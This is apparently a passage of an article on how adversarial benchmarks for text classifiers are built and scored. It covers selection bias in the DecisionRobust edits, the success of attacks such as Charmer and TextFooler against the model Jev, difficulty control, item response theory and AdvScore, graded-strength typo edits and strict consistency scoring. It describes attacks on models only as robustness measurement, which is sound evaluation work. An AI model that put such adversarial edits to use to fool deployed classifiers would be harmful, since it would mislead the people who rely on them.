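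The check also introduces a bias. Language models that check labels can share weaknesses with the tested models, and here they had to answer every edited question correctly. The benchmark therefore excludes any edited question that GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V4-Flash got wrong, which favours models with similar strengths. OpenAI Decisions, which runs on GPT-6 Luna and comes from the same company as GPT-5 mini, had the highest accuracy under attack of all 30 models. It may well be the most robust, but it is also the model that this design could help most.

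### Which models lost the most

The scores on the 141 edits follow the pattern in the simulation:

| Models | Part in building the test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | guided the edits and helped choose them | 97.9% | 27.0% | 71 points |
| Five other selection models | helped choose the edits | 86.4% | 51.2% | 35 points |
| 24 held-out models | none | 78.7% | 59.5% | 19 points |

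(The last two rows are simple averages over the models.)

The held-out models had less accuracy to lose, but the pattern holds in relative terms. Jev lost 72% of its accuracy, the other selection models lost 41% of theirs, and the held-out models lost 24%. Jev's clean accuracy is probably inflated too, since step 3 counted a model as fooled only where that model had been right before. These scores therefore can't show that Jev is less robust than its competitors.

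The attacks that searched hardest produced the edits most specific to Jev. The table covers edits that passed the label check, before selection by transfer:

| Attack | Average queries to Jev | Success against Jev | Average success against the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 5,756 | 93.1% | 20.3% |
| SememePSO | 2,027 | 37.4% | 12.2% |
| TextFooler | 329 | 17.0% | 9.4% |
| DeepWordBug | 115 | 20.3% | 8.5% |
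| StressTest | 13 | 5.9% | 5.3% |
| SCPN | 11 | 5.4% | 8.5% |

Charmer's edits were more than four times as successful against Jev as against the other models, while SCPN's paraphrases did slightly worse against Jev. The attacks covered different mixes of tasks, so the rows are only roughly comparable. To build a fair fixed set, a maker can therefore use attacks that make few queries, but their edits are weaker. Charmer still had the highest success rate against all six models.

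A held-out model can still be related to the six models used to choose the edits. Three held-out models, KEV-27B, GEV-26B and Liquid d1-3B, come from developers who also had a model among the six. These three lost 23 points on average and the other 21 lost 19, but with only three models, that difference is too small to mean much.

Most of the ranking is also uncertain, because 141 edits give each score a margin of error of about eight points either way. Sixteen of the 24 held-out models scored between 51% and 62%, and the top two, OpenAI Decisions (77.9%) and PPLX-Decider-27B (75.9%), were two texts apart. Sorting by attack success rate instead would put GLiNER2.5-Decide-340M first, even though it classified only about half of the original texts correctly.

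Lan and colleagues also plan to release the pool of at least 3,932 edits that had passed the label check, from which they selected those that transferred. A random sample of 1,000, reviewed by people, would be an easier test than the 141 edits, but its margin of error would be only about three points, or slightly more because some edits come from the same original text. It would also treat the five other selection models like the held-out ones, though it would still be unfair to Jev.

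### Controlling for difficulty

One way to correct the scores is to separate the difficulty of the test from the quality of the model. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, divide a test into levels of difficulty. If a share $p(h)$ of the items has difficulty $h$, and a model gets a share $R(h)$ of those items right, then

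$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_h p(h)\,R(h).$$

Adding hard items changes the shares $p(h)$ but does not change $R(h)$, provided that the items at each level are still a fair sample of the original items at that level. The maker can then measure $R(h)$ on the hard test, put the original shares into the formula, and recover the accuracy on the original test.

This works for model B in the simulation. On A's 100 errors, B gets 58% of the hard texts and 98% of the easy ones right. In the original collection, 20% of the texts were hard, so B's corrected accuracy is

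$$0.2 \times 58\% + 0.8 \times 98\% = 90\%,$$

which is its true accuracy. The estimate is imprecise, though, because only 16 of A's errors are easy texts, and one more mistake by B on those would lower the result by five points.

The correction fails for A, which gets 0% at both levels and so has a corrected accuracy of 0%. The texts at each level are a fair sample for B but not for A, because they were chosen because A got them wrong. Difficulty control can correct for a test that is hard in general, but not for one aimed at a particular model.

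Mehrbakhsh and colleagues therefore want difficulty to be independent of the models under test. They measure it by the average error of a group of models and warn that these models must use techniques from before the benchmark became adversarial. Old models that nobody plans to deploy are useful for this.

The decomposition also shows changes that an average hides. In one image classification example, a small neural network scored 77% on the original mix of images and 69% on an adversarial mix. The eight-point drop combines several effects. The adversarial mix contained more hard images, which lowered the score, but training on them also made the network better at hard images and sometimes worse at easy ones.

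The main obstacle with edited texts is that they have no original mix of easy and hard items to return to. DecisionRobust's edits come from attack software, and nobody knows how often users of a decision model would write similar text. A benchmark maker can still report accuracy at each level of difficulty, which at least keeps readers from mistaking a change in the mix for a change in the models.

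### Item response theory

Testing organisations have long used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. In a common version, the probability that test-taker $i$ answers item $j$ correctly is

$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\gamma_j(\beta_i-\theta_j)}},$$

where $\beta_i$ is the test-taker's ability, $\theta_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $\gamma_j$ is its discrimination, which measures how strongly the answer depends on ability. Software finds the values that best fit a table of who answered what correctly. The test-takers can be people, models or both.

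Take an item with difficulty 1 and discrimination 2, and compare it with one whose discrimination is 0:

| Ability | Chance of a correct answer, discrimination 2 | Chance of a correct answer, discrimination 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 88% | 50% |

Two items can have the same success rate even if one separates strong test-takers from weak ones and the other is answered correctly only by chance. In a group whose average ability is 1, for example, about half may answer each item correctly. "What is a capital of Georgia?" is an item of the second kind, because the expected answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi.

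Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, use the theory to measure whether a question is harder for models than for people. They take the average ability of the people who are above average for people, $\beta_H$, and of the models that are above average for models, $\beta_M$. The margin $\mu_j$ is the difference between these two groups' chances of answering item $j$ correctly. Their measure, AdvScore, is

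$$\text{AdvScore}_j = \frac{\mu_j}{1+\delta_j}\,(1+\kappa_j).$$

Here $\delta_j$ measures how much the most skilled people differ in their chances of answering correctly, which may be a sign of an ambiguous question. The bonus $\kappa_j$ rewards discrimination and equals $1-e^{-\gamma_j}$ in this version of the theory.

Suppose skilled people have an ability of 1.5 and skilled models 0.5. For the item in the table, their chances of answering it correctly are 73% and 27%, so the margin is 0.46. With $\gamma_j = 2$, the bonus is 0.86. If $\delta_j$ is 0.1, the item's AdvScore is $0.46/1.1 \times 1.86 = 0.78$.

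Sung and colleagues applied this to four datasets, using 9,347 human responses and ten models from 2020 to 2024. The score for a dataset is the average over its items:

| Dataset | Task | Margin | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | answering trivia questions | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| TrickMe | answering trivia questions | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2 | judging whether a claim is true | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle | answering two-step questions | −0.12 | −0.21 |

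FM2, the only classification task of the four, had been easier for skilled models than for skilled people since 2022. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score fell sharply over the next four years. Models have improved much since then, so all four scores would probably be lower today.

AdvQA's first place is less impressive because Sung and colleagues made that dataset themselves and rewarded the writers whose questions had the highest AdvScores. Most of the questions also date from 2023, so models had had less time to improve on them. When models beat people, the formula raises an item's score for ambiguity instead of lowering it, because the margin is negative and dividing it by $1+\delta_j$ moves it closer to zero.

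For a benchmark of edited texts, the human responses would be the most useful part. If an edit reverses the sentiment of a review but the answer key isn't updated, skilled people will give the true answer and be marked wrong. The margin between humans and models will then be small or negative, even if every model fails by that key.

AdvScore doesn't correct for targeting any better than difficulty control does. The theory gives each model one ability for all items, but a text chosen because A failed on it is harder for A than for other models of the same ability. A maker could detect this by estimating A's ability on ordinary texts and comparing its predicted score on the hard test with its actual score. In the simulation, A's predicted score would be 64% and its actual score 0%.

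Collecting the human responses also takes a lot of work. Sung and colleagues collected 1,839 responses from 172 people, including teams of trivia experts, for AdvQA's 182 questions. That much work is feasible for a set the size of DecisionRobust's 141 edits, but not for the thousands of examples in AdvGLUE.

### Refreshing the texts

A maker can also keep a test hard by replacing its texts regularly, which prevents models from memorising the answers. But the selection problem returns if the maker always chooses new texts that the current leader gets wrong, because that model will then lose points on the next version. Choosing texts that a changing panel of older models gets wrong would avoid this.

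Scores on different versions aren't directly comparable either, since one version may be harder than another. The maker can carry over some of the old texts and use them, with item response theory, to put both versions on the same scale.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) combines a public sample with a hidden set. Its 544 questions are easy for people, and 58% include an image. Kelly and colleagues used item response theory to choose 112 questions for release, favouring those that separate stronger models from weaker ones well, and kept the other 432 private. The public questions ranked models almost exactly as the full set did (correlation 0.97), partly because they belong to the full set and earlier results helped to select them. The private questions can then reveal whether a developer has tuned a model to the public ones. Kelly and colleagues still recommend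 adding new questions continually, because people will expect models to be reliable at more and more tasks.

### Edits of graded strength

Raising the strength of a live attack can make a test harder without the need to select texts. *From Adversarial Arms Race to Model-centric Evaluation* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2023) presents RobTest, a toolkit that covers eight kinds of edits, including typos, look-alike letters, synonyms and changes in sentence structure. Strength is how much of the text the edits change. For each kind of edit, RobTest generates at least 100 versions of a text at each level of strength.

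Some of the edits follow fixed rules and use no information from any model, so they can't be aimed at one. Others use the tested model's probabilities to choose which words to edit. The toolkit reports the average accuracy over all versions of a text, and also the share of texts for which the model gets every version right. These are the results for typos in film reviews, with RoBERTa as the classifier:

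| Strength | Average accuracy, rule-based typos | Every version right, rule-based typos | Every version right, guided typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no edits) | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.3% |
| 0.05 | 90.1% | 35.5% | 66.3% |
| 0.1 | 84.5% | 13.5% | 45.0% |
| 0.3 | 65.5% | 0.4% | 18.8% |
| 0.6 | 54.4% | 0.1% | 5.8% |

At the lowest strength, RoBERTa classified about 90% of the edited reviews correctly, but it got every edited version right for only about a third of the original reviews. A user who makes an occasional typo would hardly notice a problem, but someone willing to try 100 versions would usually get past the classifier. Surprisingly, guided typos caused errors on fewer reviews than rule-based typos did. Chen and colleagues suggest that the guided attack tries fewer possibilities because it edits only the words it ranks as important.

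If all good models score 99% at a strength of 0.05, a benchmark maker can compare them at 0.1 or 0.2, where their scores may differ. At 0.3, models like RoBERTa classify hardly any review correctly under every rule-based typo, so counting those reviews is no longer a useful way to compare them, but their average scores can still differ.

Labels limit how far the maker can go. Chen and colleagues had people check edits from three earlier kinds of attack and found that only 20.0–31.5% were valid. Stronger edits were mostly less valid, and strength predicted validity better than grammar, sentence similarity or fluency did. Their overall score therefore gives the most weight to weak edits. Starting from the strongest level, it combines the running score $V$ with the score $s_t$ at the next weaker level:

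$$V_t = \beta V_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,s_t.$$

With their setting of $\beta = 0.5$, half of the final score comes from the weakest edits, a quarter from the next level, and so on. They write that a smaller $\beta$ emphasises strong edits, but in this formula it emphasises weak ones. This weighting reduces the influence of invalid edits without removing them, so a benchmark maker would still need human checks at each level before comparing models at that level.

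### Counting only consistent answers

A test can also become harder through a stricter scoring rule. Kelly and colleagues grouped their 544 questions into 136 families of four similar questions and asked each model every question six times. A model's strict score for a family is the chance that four answers drawn at random for each question would all be correct. If it got question $j$ right $c_j$ times out of six, this is

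$$\prod_{j=1}^{4} \binom{c_j}{4} \bigg/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

Suppose a model gets three of the questions right all six times and the fourth right five times. Then 23 of its 24 answers are correct, or 96%, but its strict score is only $5/15$, or 33%.

The five best models look much more different under this rule:

| Model | Accuracy on one try | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
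| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |

Under strict scoring, the average falls from about 97% to 86%, and the gap between first and fifth place grows from 2 points to 12. The uncertainty also grows, from about 1.6 points either way to between 4 and 6. Measured in standard errors, the gap increases from 1.9 to 3.0, so strict scoring separates the models better, but the improvement is much smaller than the increase in points. The difference between the first two models could still be due to chance if their scores are treated as independent.

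Humanity's First Exam also selected its questions for model failures, though less severely than AdvGLUE or DecisionRobust. An original question qualified if any of five models got it wrong in any of four tries. A question that each model gets wrong only 5% of the time would still have a 64% chance of qualifying. For the variations on each question, the panel grew to seven models, with three from Google, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. OpenAI's newer models took three of the top four places. They may be better, but a question that an older Claude or Gemini model got wrong may also be harder for its successors.

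For a family of questions to pass the first check, at least three of four people had to solve its original question. People then reviewed the 251 families that passed and removed 115, mostly because of ambiguities, wrong answers or unfaithful variations. On the original questions in the final set, individuals were right 90.8% of the time. Kelly and colleagues did not test people on the variations, but if a person's errors on the four versions of a question were independent, they would get all four right only 68% of the time. A strict score of 86% therefore doesn't imply that models are less consistent than people.

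A benchmark of text classifiers could apply the same rule to several edits of one review and give credit only if the model classifies all of them correctly. It would need more reliable labels, because one wrong label would make a correct model lose credit for the whole group. If 5% of labels were wrong at random, a perfect model would score 95% on single texts but only 81% on groups of four. The test would also need groups with different correct labels, because a classifier could be consistent simply by labeling every text toxic.
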